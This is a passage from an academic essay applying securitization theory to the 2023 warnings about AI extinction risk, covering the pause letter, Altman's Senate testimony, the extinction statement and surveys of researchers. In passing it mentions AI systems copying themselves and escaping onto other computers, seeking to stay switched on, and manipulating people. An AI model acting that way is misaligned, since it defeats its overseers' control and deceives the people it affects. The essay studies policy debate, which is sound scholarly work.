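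Salter's tally of audiences has problems as well. DARPA ran the programme, so it was more like an applicant seeking approval than an audience granting it. The larger problem is the Senate, which Salter's own definition would place in the elite audience because senators are political decision-makers. McGuire places Congress as a whole in the elite audience, along with security officials and the media. Her other audience is a "populist" one of citizens, who then accept or reject what the elite has done.

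Salter's choice has some justification. The Manhattan Institute's *Privacy Paranoia*, an opinion piece by a supporter of the programme, blamed a vote against it on misleading media coverage that had played on Americans' fear of Big Brother. If senators were responding to public alarm, arguments from the popular setting had reached them and may well have worked. But the label "popular" leaves out the main reason the Senate mattered, which is that only Congress could stop funding the programme.

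The move may not have failed completely. National Review noted that some of the office's work would continue elsewhere in DARPA, and *Big Brother Will Be Watching America* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, finds that components of the programme survived in classified projects at the National Security Agency. The law that ended the funding exempted certain counter-terrorism tools described in a classified annex, so Congress permitted backstage some of what it had refused in public. On Salter's fourth question, Poindexter's office lost its powers while other officials gained similar ones, a more complicated outcome than rejection by the popular audience.

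### Three streams

Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert tried to supply the missing connections between audiences in their chapter *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* (2010). They used political scientist John Kingdon's model of policymaking, in which three streams run mostly separately. In the first, people come to see something as a problem. In the second, specialists work out possible solutions, often before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. Policy tends to change when the three come together. After a ferry disaster, for example, a government facing an election may adopt a safety design that engineers have recommended for years.

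Léonard and Kaunert assigned an audience to each stream. In the *problem* stream, the securitizing actor has to convince other decision-makers that the threat deserves attention. In the *policy* stream, the audience is specialists and technocrats, who respond to knowledge, rationality and efficiency. In the *politics* stream, it is mainly the general public, which exerts influence through the public mood, pressure groups, campaigns and election results.

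This scheme has fewer categories than Salter's because it groups officials with scientists. It also gives the audiences different jobs within one process. A frightened public cannot produce a policy if no specialist has a workable proposal, and a good proposal may wait for years if ministers see no problem for it to solve. McGuire also uses Kingdon's idea of the policy entrepreneur, a person who has a solution ready and waits for a suitable problem. She thinks securitizing actors often behave like this, which would explain why the measures they propose are sometimes older than the emergency.

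Léonard and Kaunert illustrated their scheme with a 2003 British proposal to set up transit processing centres outside the European Union for asylum seekers. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* summarizes their account, in which the proposal failed because the British government could not persuade the audience in any of the streams. In the problem stream, it did not convince other members of the government and the political elite. In the policy stream, it did not convince the British officials and specialists who worked on asylum. In the politics stream, it did not convince other EU governments or large parts of the European public.

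The case shows how to use the scheme but offers little help in deciding which audience matters most. When every audience rejects a proposal, nobody can tell whose refusal was enough to stop it. The politics stream also combines groups with very different powers. Other EU governments could refuse to cooperate with the plan, while a Dutch or Italian voter who disliked it could only hope that their government would listen.

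### Whose consent is necessary?

In *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022), Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert object to both Salter's model and the one Kaunert developed earlier with Léonard. They write that lists of audiences can become "a bottomless pit". Salter himself said that his four settings were the minimum for his case and that other cases might need more. A securitizing actor has limited time and must concentrate on the people whose agreement is necessary, but neither model includes an account of who those people are or why only their consent is essential.

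The second half of this objection is more serious than the first. Many useful classifications have no natural limit, and a researcher can stop adding categories when they no longer help. But CATSA's executives could have spent years persuading auditors and academics without getting any closer to a new mandate, and they could not have foreseen this from Salter's four types.

Wertman and Kaunert sort audiences by the source of their authority, developing Balzacq's distinction between formal and moral support. A *legal audience* is a body that must consent to the proposed measure under the state's rules. A *political audience* is one whose consent the securitizing actor or another audience believes is essential, although the law does not require it. Who counts as a political audience depends on these beliefs, so it can vary from one leader to the next, even when the law and the threat are the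 same.

Their main example is Austria-Hungary's decision to attack Serbia in 1914. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, and the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad, argued that Serbia threatened the empire's existence and that only war would remove the threat. Emperor Franz Joseph was the legal audience because he had the constitutional authority to declare war without consulting anyone in Budapest. But he insisted on the support of the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, and wanted a promise of German help in case Russia defended Serbia, so Tisza and the German leadership became political audiences.

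Germany gave its promise, the "blank cheque", in the first week of July. Tisza held out longer because he feared a war with Russia. He agreed only after learning of the German promise and of evidence that Serbs had been involved in the murder, and even then he insisted that the empire send Serbia an ultimatum first. It sent one on 23 July and declared war five days later. Tisza had no legal power to prevent any of this, but he affected the timing of the war and the way it began.

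The example is also useful because it concerns a monarchy in which the public had almost no say, whereas Salter had written mainly with democracies in mind. The legal and political categories apply to both kinds of state, because in each someone has the authority to decide but may feel unable to use it alone.

A body can also be an audience and a securitizing actor at the same time. Wertman and Kaunert call this *positional duality*. In 1967 the Israeli army asked the cabinet to approve a pre-emptive attack on Egypt. The cabinet accepted that the threat was existential but would not go to war without American support. The cabinet was then both the army's legal audience and a securitizing actor trying to persuade Washington.

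Wertman and Kaunert's definitions are clearer than some of their examples. They cite the British vote on Iraq in 2003 as a case of formal support from a parliament, although by their own definitions the House of Commons was only a political audience. They treat a similar Israeli case more carefully, noting that Yitzhak Rabin needed only his government's approval for the Oslo Accords with the Palestinians and went to parliament for wider legitimacy.

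Identifying a political audience can be hard, since it means finding out whose support leaders thought they needed. Politicians like support from everyone, and they may say afterwards that somebody's backing was indispensable when it was merely welcome. If any group a leader mentions can qualify, the category could become as open-ended as Salter's list. Delay is probably the best evidence that a group's consent was needed. Berchtold and Conrad wanted to move against Serbia soon after the murder but had to wait for Tisza to agree. When a government goes ahead before a group has answered, it presumably did not regard that group's consent as essential.

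Scholars also disagree about how to interpret silence. Wertman and Kaunert count an audience as supporting a move if it agrees or does not oppose it, whereas Salter counted the Auditor-General's neutrality as a rejection. It seems reasonable to treat silence as consent when a body has the power to object and knows that a decision is coming. The Auditor-General had no such power over CATSA's mandate, so in that case silence was neither support nor rejection.

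The legal category fits badly when the law allows the securitizing actor to act alone, such as a president who can issue an order without a vote. The actor and the legal audience are then the same person, and only political audiences remain to be persuaded.

### Using the schemes together

The three schemes classify the same people in different ways.

| Who is listening | Salter | Léonard and Kaunert | Wertman and Kaunert |
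|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Popular | Politics | Political, if a decision-maker thinks its support essential; legal only in a binding referendum |
| Heads of government and ministers | Elite | Problem | Legal, if the law gives them the decision; otherwise often political |
| Legislature | Elite by definition, but "popular" in the case of Total Information Awareness | Problem or politics | Legal, if the measure needs a law or money; otherwise possibly political |
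| Officials and auditors | Technocratic | Policy | Usually neither, unless a law gives them the decision |
| Academic and technical experts | Scientific | Policy | Usually neither, unless a decision-maker insists on their approval |
| Foreign governments | No separate type | Politics | Often political; legal if a treaty requires their consent |

The last column contains many conditions because the legal and political categories depend on the measure as well as the group. A legislature may be the legal audience for a new statute but have no formal part in a minister's decision to hold a conference. Salter's types depend less on the measure, because a scientist expects much the same kind of evidence whatever the government plans to do.

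The two approaches therefore work well together. Salter's types help explain how people are persuaded, and the distinction between legal and political audiences identifies whose consent is needed. In 2003, for example, Congress was an elite audience that had heard popular arguments about privacy, and it was the legal audience for Total Information Awareness because the programme needed congressional funding. This description explains the senators' vote without calling them "popular". It is simplest to follow McGuire and place legislatures in the elite type, and to reserve "popular" for the public.

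For the AI warnings of 2023, each group needs both classifications, and the second has to be made separately for each proposed measure. Some groups will be neither legal nor political audiences. They may still have had an influence by persuading people whose consent was necessary, but there has to be evidence that this persuasion took place. Kingdon's streams are also a reason to check the timing, because the warnings may have had less influence on a solution than its later publicity suggests if officials had already prepared it.

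## What did the 2023 warnings ask people to accept?

The people who warned about AI in 2023 wanted different things. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a temporary stop to training the most powerful systems. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency (the official record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, proposed no measures.

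| | Referent object | Threat | Remedy | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March letter | Society, humanity and civilization | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | A pause of at least six months, or a government moratorium if that fails; new regulation | AI laboratories, then governments |
| Altman's testimony | The world, with some emphasis on American leadership and democratic values | Serious but mostly unspecified harm | A licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits | The United States Senate |
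| Extinction statement | Humanity, by implication | Extinction | None, only a "global priority" | Nobody in particular |

### A pause, a licence and a priority

The March letter has the longest list of dangers. The institute asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, and whether they should automate even fulfilling jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter does not use the word "extinction". People who feared unemployment or the end of the species could agree with it for different reasons.

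The institute asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

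Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed how narrow the request was. It applied to a "very small pool of actors" and could take the form of a limit on the computation used in a single training run. The institute believed the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on. As a precedent, it cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. It conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months.

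The letter therefore contained two proposals with different audiences. A voluntary pause, modelled on Asilomar, required a few company heads to agree but no new law. A moratorium required a government with the legal power to forbid otherwise lawful research, and was the part of the letter closest to what the Copenhagen School meant by an exceptional measure.

Altman's testimony was vaguer about the danger. In his opening statement he mentioned "serious risks" but not extinction. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, then quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered with his views on employment. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst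 fear and that Altman had not yet told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways.

Altman was much clearer about the remedy. When Senator John Kennedy asked for reforms in plain English, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. He thought the amount of computing power was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for artificial general intelligence,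 which might take a long time to arrive, and that the models of 2023 did not call for it.

Altman rejected the pause. He told Senator Josh Hawley that "the frame of the letter is wrong", because nobody knew what would happen after the six months, and that models should instead have to meet set standards. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. OpenAI could therefore have gone half a year without training a larger model while disagreeing with the letter, so its behaviour alone would have been poor evidence that it accepted the pause.

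A person could also sign the letter without fully agreeing with it. Marcus had signed, but he told Hawley that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted someone outside the company to review a system's safety before its release to very large numbers of people, but he was not sure that the training of a particular model had to stop.

The Center for AI Safety avoided such disagreements by not proposing a remedy. Its one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble says the purpose was to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge. This means that worried experts would learn how many others were worried, and would know that everyone else had learned it too. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that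 the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement made the same day, says the organizers hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people consider acceptable.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) fills some of the gaps. In it, Hendrycks addressed the AI industry and "governments around the world", called for institutions and "global action", and said the danger required as much effort as preventing nuclear war, but he did not name a law or a treaty. The statement could win broad agreement because accepting it committed nobody to anything in particular. Altman could sign it two weeks after rejecting the pause, alongside people who had demanded one.

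### Threat language and risk language

These texts differ in tone as well as in their demands, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells developed a way to compare it. They studied 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They chose texts whose authors had official authority or recognized expertise, and included some with conflicting views of the risks. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

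Following earlier research on climate adaptation, they distinguished three ways of talking about a problem. *Threat-based* language describes direct harm to something valued and justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy, in the name of survival. *Risk-based* language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions, such as safety margins. In *normal politics*, people treat the problem as something to manage and trade off against other goods.

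Across the collection, "risk" appeared 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only seven times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. Only two of the 25 texts belonged to normal politics, one of them a 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, the secretary of state.

The clearest contrast is between President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They think the difference reflects each institution's purpose, since a national security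 commission focuses on rivals, while a White House directing civilian departments focuses on rules.

They also considered whether the party in power explained the difference, because most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's own order of December 2020 on trustworthy AI in government leaned towards the milder language of risk. Because that order came more than two years before the extinction warnings, the risk language in Biden's order is not by itself a sign of their influence.

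Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based because it presents AI as an existential threat to humanity and calls for urgent action. The statement also goes beyond ordinary risk management by grouping AI with dangers, such as nuclear war, that have led governments to take exceptional measures.

This reading is defensible, but the statement's wording does not settle it. The sentence uses "risk" twice and never uses "threat". It sets no deadline, and people "mitigate" a danger they expect to live with. The argument depends mostly on the comparison with nuclear war, which can support either reading because governments have dealt with nuclear weapons through both emergency planning and decades of routine inspections.

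The same study also examines the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists that produced statements in 2023 and 2024 warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these statements as risk-based because the scientists proposed international governance and did not call for extraordinary measures. The danger they described was as great as the one in the Center for AI Safety's sentence. The main difference is that the scientists proposed a moderate remedy, while the center left its readers to infer one from the comparison with nuclear war.

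Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite neither the March letter nor Altman's testimony. By their criteria, the letter would probably be mixed, since its demand for a moratorium uses threat-based language and its proposals for audits and liability use risk-based language. The testimony would be mostly risk-based. Of the three warnings, the letter comes closest to a complete securitizing move. The extinction statement names an existential threat but no exceptional action, and Altman asked the senators for the kind of regulator that already existed for drugs and nuclear power.

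The study measures what people said about AI and has no evidence on how anyone received it. A count of codings can show that Biden's staff wrote about regulation much more than about enemies, but not whether the warnings reached them or whether they believed them.

### Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

Altman told the senators that American leadership in AI was "critical", and that one danger of a new agency was that it might slow American companies down and let China move ahead. This is a strange worry to have about a technology that might endanger everyone, but it is common. Sears found the same combination of national rivalry and shared danger in much older disputes.

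The abstract of Sears's 2023 dissertation, in *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, attributes the outcome mainly to consensus or rivalry among the great powers. Rivalry matters so much because the same technology can prompt a warning on behalf of humanity or on behalf of the nation. States have a reason to restrain themselves together if a weapon endangers everyone, but each has a reason to build it quickly if the enemy may get it first.

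The attempt to control atomic energy shows how a warning about a rival nation can outweigh a warning about humanity. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The Americans would give up their bombs only once inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans still had bombs. Leaders on both sides could agree that the weapon endangered humanity, but each side treated the other as the more urgent danger. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

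*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers a rival to Sears's explanation. It criticizes existing accounts of these failures as ad hoc and looks for the cause in how people think about time, since anyone who warns of human extinction is also claiming that humanity's time may be finite. But Sears's account is the one people have applied directly to AI.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would soon far exceed human abilities and argued that the United States must treat this as a matter of national security and build such AI before China does. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay as national securitization. The essay's referent object is the "free world", represented by the United States, and the main threat comes from rivals such as China.

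A critic of Aschenbrenner's essay used Sears's finding to argue against it. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner wrote "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and only one of his seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity. The critic argued that this kind of language came before failure in Sears's cases. Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause almost without argument, and the critic argued that American leaders who adopted his language would rule out a pause or a joint international project and might start a race that did not yet exist.

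Aschenbrenner's answer was that a lead of a year or two over China would give the United States time to make its systems safe. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a government that has come to see AI as a race would ever use its lead to slow down. The history of the atomic bomb is not encouraging. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Allied intelligence found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

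Still, Sears's cases do not fully support the critic's argument. Rivalry between great powers may produce both the language of national security and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Measures taken for national security can also protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a convention against them. A government that made AI companies guard their models from Chinese spies would similarly keep those models away from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the referent object matters less than what people identify as the threat and what they then do about it.

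The history of the 2023 warnings is hard to write in practice because an audience can adopt the alarm but change what it is about. An official who calls AI an existential issue because China might lead in it has accepted a securitizing move, but a different one from the Center for AI Safety's.

### Salter's four questions applied to AI

Salter's four questions can separate these possibilities, provided that each has a clear standard for AI.

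He asked how far an issue remains part of wider political debate. The more it does, the weaker the case that it has been securitized. For AI, remaining part of that debate means that people can still weigh the risk of extinction against other concerns and that opponents can still object. At the May 2023 hearing, for example, senators discussed songwriters' royalties, local newspapers, false information about polling places and the licensing of advanced models, and nobody suggested that survival should come before the rest. AI would no longer be part of wider debate if a government made all research on advanced AI secret and left the decisions to a closed committee, much as the United States did with research on atomic weapons after the war.

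A person accepts the threat as existential if they believe that AI could destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future, and think this likely enough for governments to act on. They need not be certain, since the signatories themselves wrote only of a risk. A minister who told parliament that AI might wipe out humanity, and that the state had a duty to prevent it, would be a "yes". Blumenthal's suggestion that a threat to humanity's existence might mean unemployment is a "no", even though he called the loss of jobs his "biggest nightmare". Later in the hearing he agreed that greater dangers might be closer than many people realized, which is a step towards "yes" but does not refer to extinction. Anyone whose fear is that a rival country will win the race is also a "no", because they want to protect the nation.

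People could accept one proposed solution and reject another, so the pause, the licensing agency and the "global priority" have to be considered separately. Altman did not accept the pause. Senator Lindsey Graham told the hearing that Congress should empower an agency to issue licences and take them away. Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because the companies it regulated would probably come to control it, and he suggested letting injured people sue instead.

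Graham's answer also shows why this question has to be kept separate from the one about the threat. He compared AI with nuclear power plants, but also with ladders, whose makers have to meet safety standards and can be sued if the product fails. The ladder comparison is an argument for consumer protection, and someone could support Altman's agency on those grounds without considering human extinction. Agreeing with the Center for AI Safety's statement commits people to very little. A government can call something a priority and spend nothing on it, so agreement is better evidence of belief in the danger than of support for any policy.

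The last question is whether anyone received new powers. A law that let an agency forbid the training of a dangerous model would grant new powers, but a promise by companies to test their own products would leave the government's powers unchanged. Many measures fall in between. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard a duty to report on the training and testing of large models as normal politics, since drug companies and aircraft makers have similar duties. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

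Altman's licensing scheme is close to that line. Governments already license medicines and reactors without declaring an emergency, so even a powerful new AI regulator would not by itself show that the warnings had succeeded. Showing that would also require evidence that its creators acted because they feared for human survival.

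## Did scientists and engineers accept the warnings?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed such fears. The best-known members of Salter's scientific audience were therefore divided, and some of them were making the securitizing move themselves.

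### Speakers and listeners

Wertman and Kaunert call this double role "positional duality" in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*. The term fits individual scientists well. Hinton, for example, was a persuaded member of the audience before he began warning others. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he said he had only recently come to think that machines might soon surpass people.

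The term fits AI research as a whole less well. Their example, the Israeli cabinet of 1967, could take a decision that bound its members, but no body in the field could accept a threat on everyone's behalf. Acceptance among researchers has to be estimated by counting individuals, and the signatures on the warnings are a poor way to do that. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the notable signatories, but also the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Thousands of researchers signed too, but a petition doesn't record who read it and declined to sign.

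### What researchers believed in October 2023

The best evidence comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The invitation offered $50 for taking part and did not mention risk. Of 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, about five months after the extinction statement and a week before the Bletchley summit.

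Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

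The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers spanned about 20 percentage points on two questions and 29 on the question about control. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

These numbers cannot all be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity and so cannot be more likely than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The 5% figure is therefore not much use as a forecast, but it suggests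 that most respondents did not dismiss the possibility.

The survey also had critics, who complained that it overstated the danger, as in Scientific American's article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Many suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is the better argument, because alarm about AI can hardly have been their reason for taking part.

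Self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was in the range of 40% to 60%. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but a tenfold gap suggests that people who choose to hear about extinction are unusual. The AI Impacts sample included some securitizing actors, since Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, are on its list of named participants, but a few such people could not have moved the median of a sample that large.

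The most useful result for the history of the warnings is the comparison with 2022. Researchers had evidently changed their minds about how fast AI was moving, but not about how dangerous it was. AI Impacts had asked two of the three questions in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the medians were the same in both years, 5% and 10%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, respondents' collective forecast of when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

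The comparison is imperfect because only 149 and 162 people answered the two extinction questions in 2022, and AI Impacts drew its 2023 sample from six venues rather than two, although respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. Still, it gives no sign that the warnings persuaded the profession. Many researchers were already worried. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites another survey from 2022, of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war. In securitization theory, acceptance follows a claim, but here many scientists had accepted the danger before anyone organized a public claim, and the extinction statement mainly let them say so together.

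### Danger without a pause

Far fewer researchers wanted AI progress to slow down. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival cannot explain the result. The question does not exactly match the Future of Life Institute's proposal, because a six-month pause would slow five years of progress only modestly. But if a pause had wide support, more than a third of respondents should have chosen a slower rate.

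They were much keener on safety research, which 70% thought society should prioritize more. Researchers can easily support this, since it restricts nobody and might pay for their work. The definition they saw was also broad, and for some it included research on bias. Grace and colleagues also described the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of getting an advanced system to do what people want rather than exactly what they ask for, and 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

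Some scientists were also condescending towards people who were worried. About 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A scientist could apparently think this and still give extinction a 5% chance.

The same criticism can be made of the experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who hear them, or that people who are already worried seek them out. Most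 of the experts surveyed (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Larger surveys since 2023 have not established how opinion has changed. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025. In the FAQ, she compared her work with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

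By late 2026 researchers appeared more willing to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. That is well above the 35% of 2023, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since someone might want to slow the few largest projects and speed up everything else.

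Engineers inside the companies had also moved toward accepting the warnings. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated AI research might run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it deliberately. They wanted the option to slow down rather than a pause, and explained that competition kept any one company or country from slowing alone. The Future of Life Institute had said much the same about competition in 2023, when the leading laboratories ignored its letter.

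The warnings became more urgent. Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. None of this can explain what governments did in 2023, but it suggests that progress in AI did more than the open letters to change researchers' minds about remedies.

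### The case against the warnings

LeCun objected that the danger was implausible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from Lex Fridman podcast interviews, including one with him. LeCun expected developers to build advanced AI gradually and to find countermeasures along the way, as people had with earlier technologies. He argued that an AI system trying to manipulate somebody would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would work like a spam filter. He also expected new discoveries to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting and decisive advantage.

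Koçak and colleagues compared this with the reasoning of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible. For Yampolskiy, guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs, then keeping it that way for a century or more while it modified itself. He argues that humanity could not recover from a failure the way a company can recover from an ordinary security breach.

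LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what AI could already do, but they differed over how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's argument works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, while Yampolskiy's depends on at least one being too large for that. Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk on the podcast were generally about forecasts and causes like these, and rarely about present facts. Scientists are used to settling such questions with evidence, but in 2023 no experiment could settle this dispute.

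Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power, had a different complaint. According to *Measuring the Machine*, virtually all critics of the two open letters said the letters did not adequately address the problems AI was already causing. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, was among those who noted that some of the main signatories ran the companies developing AI and could have stopped development themselves.

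Whittaker's point applies better to the May statement than to the March letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the statement, so they had never promised to pause. But it was reasonable to wonder why they kept making a product they thought might end humanity.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* sided with the critics, arguing that talk of AI destroying humanity suited the technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing. Such arguments question the threat, but they also concern who gains authority when a society accepts a security claim, which was the Copenhagen School's reason for distrusting securitization. On this view, the warnings would be harmful even if the danger were real, because the companies would end up advising governments on how to contain it.

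The usual reply is that people can worry about both. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey did, with 86% saying that false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, 73% saying the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% of worsening inequality. Some remedies, such as independent audits and legal liability, could also address both.

That reply is convincing about beliefs but less so about policy. Bareis and colleagues point out that attention is limited, so attention given to one possible future is taken from another or from a present problem. Remedies can also differ in whom they protect. A licence required only for the most powerful models would not help someone wrongly refused a loan because of a crude scoring program. Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction distracts members of the public.

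The quarrel also made the profession look more polarized than it was. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Almost two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad results. On the podcast, by contrast, only 16 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk were neutral, though podcast hosts have good reasons to invite guests with strong opinions.

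*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two clusters in its smaller sample: people who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Scientists may well lean towards one view or the other, but their estimates of existential risk vary so widely that counting them as supporters or opponents would misdescribe most of them.

### Weak assumptions

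Bareis and colleagues examined the quality of the arguments. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and off-topic items, and read the remaining 81 papers closely.

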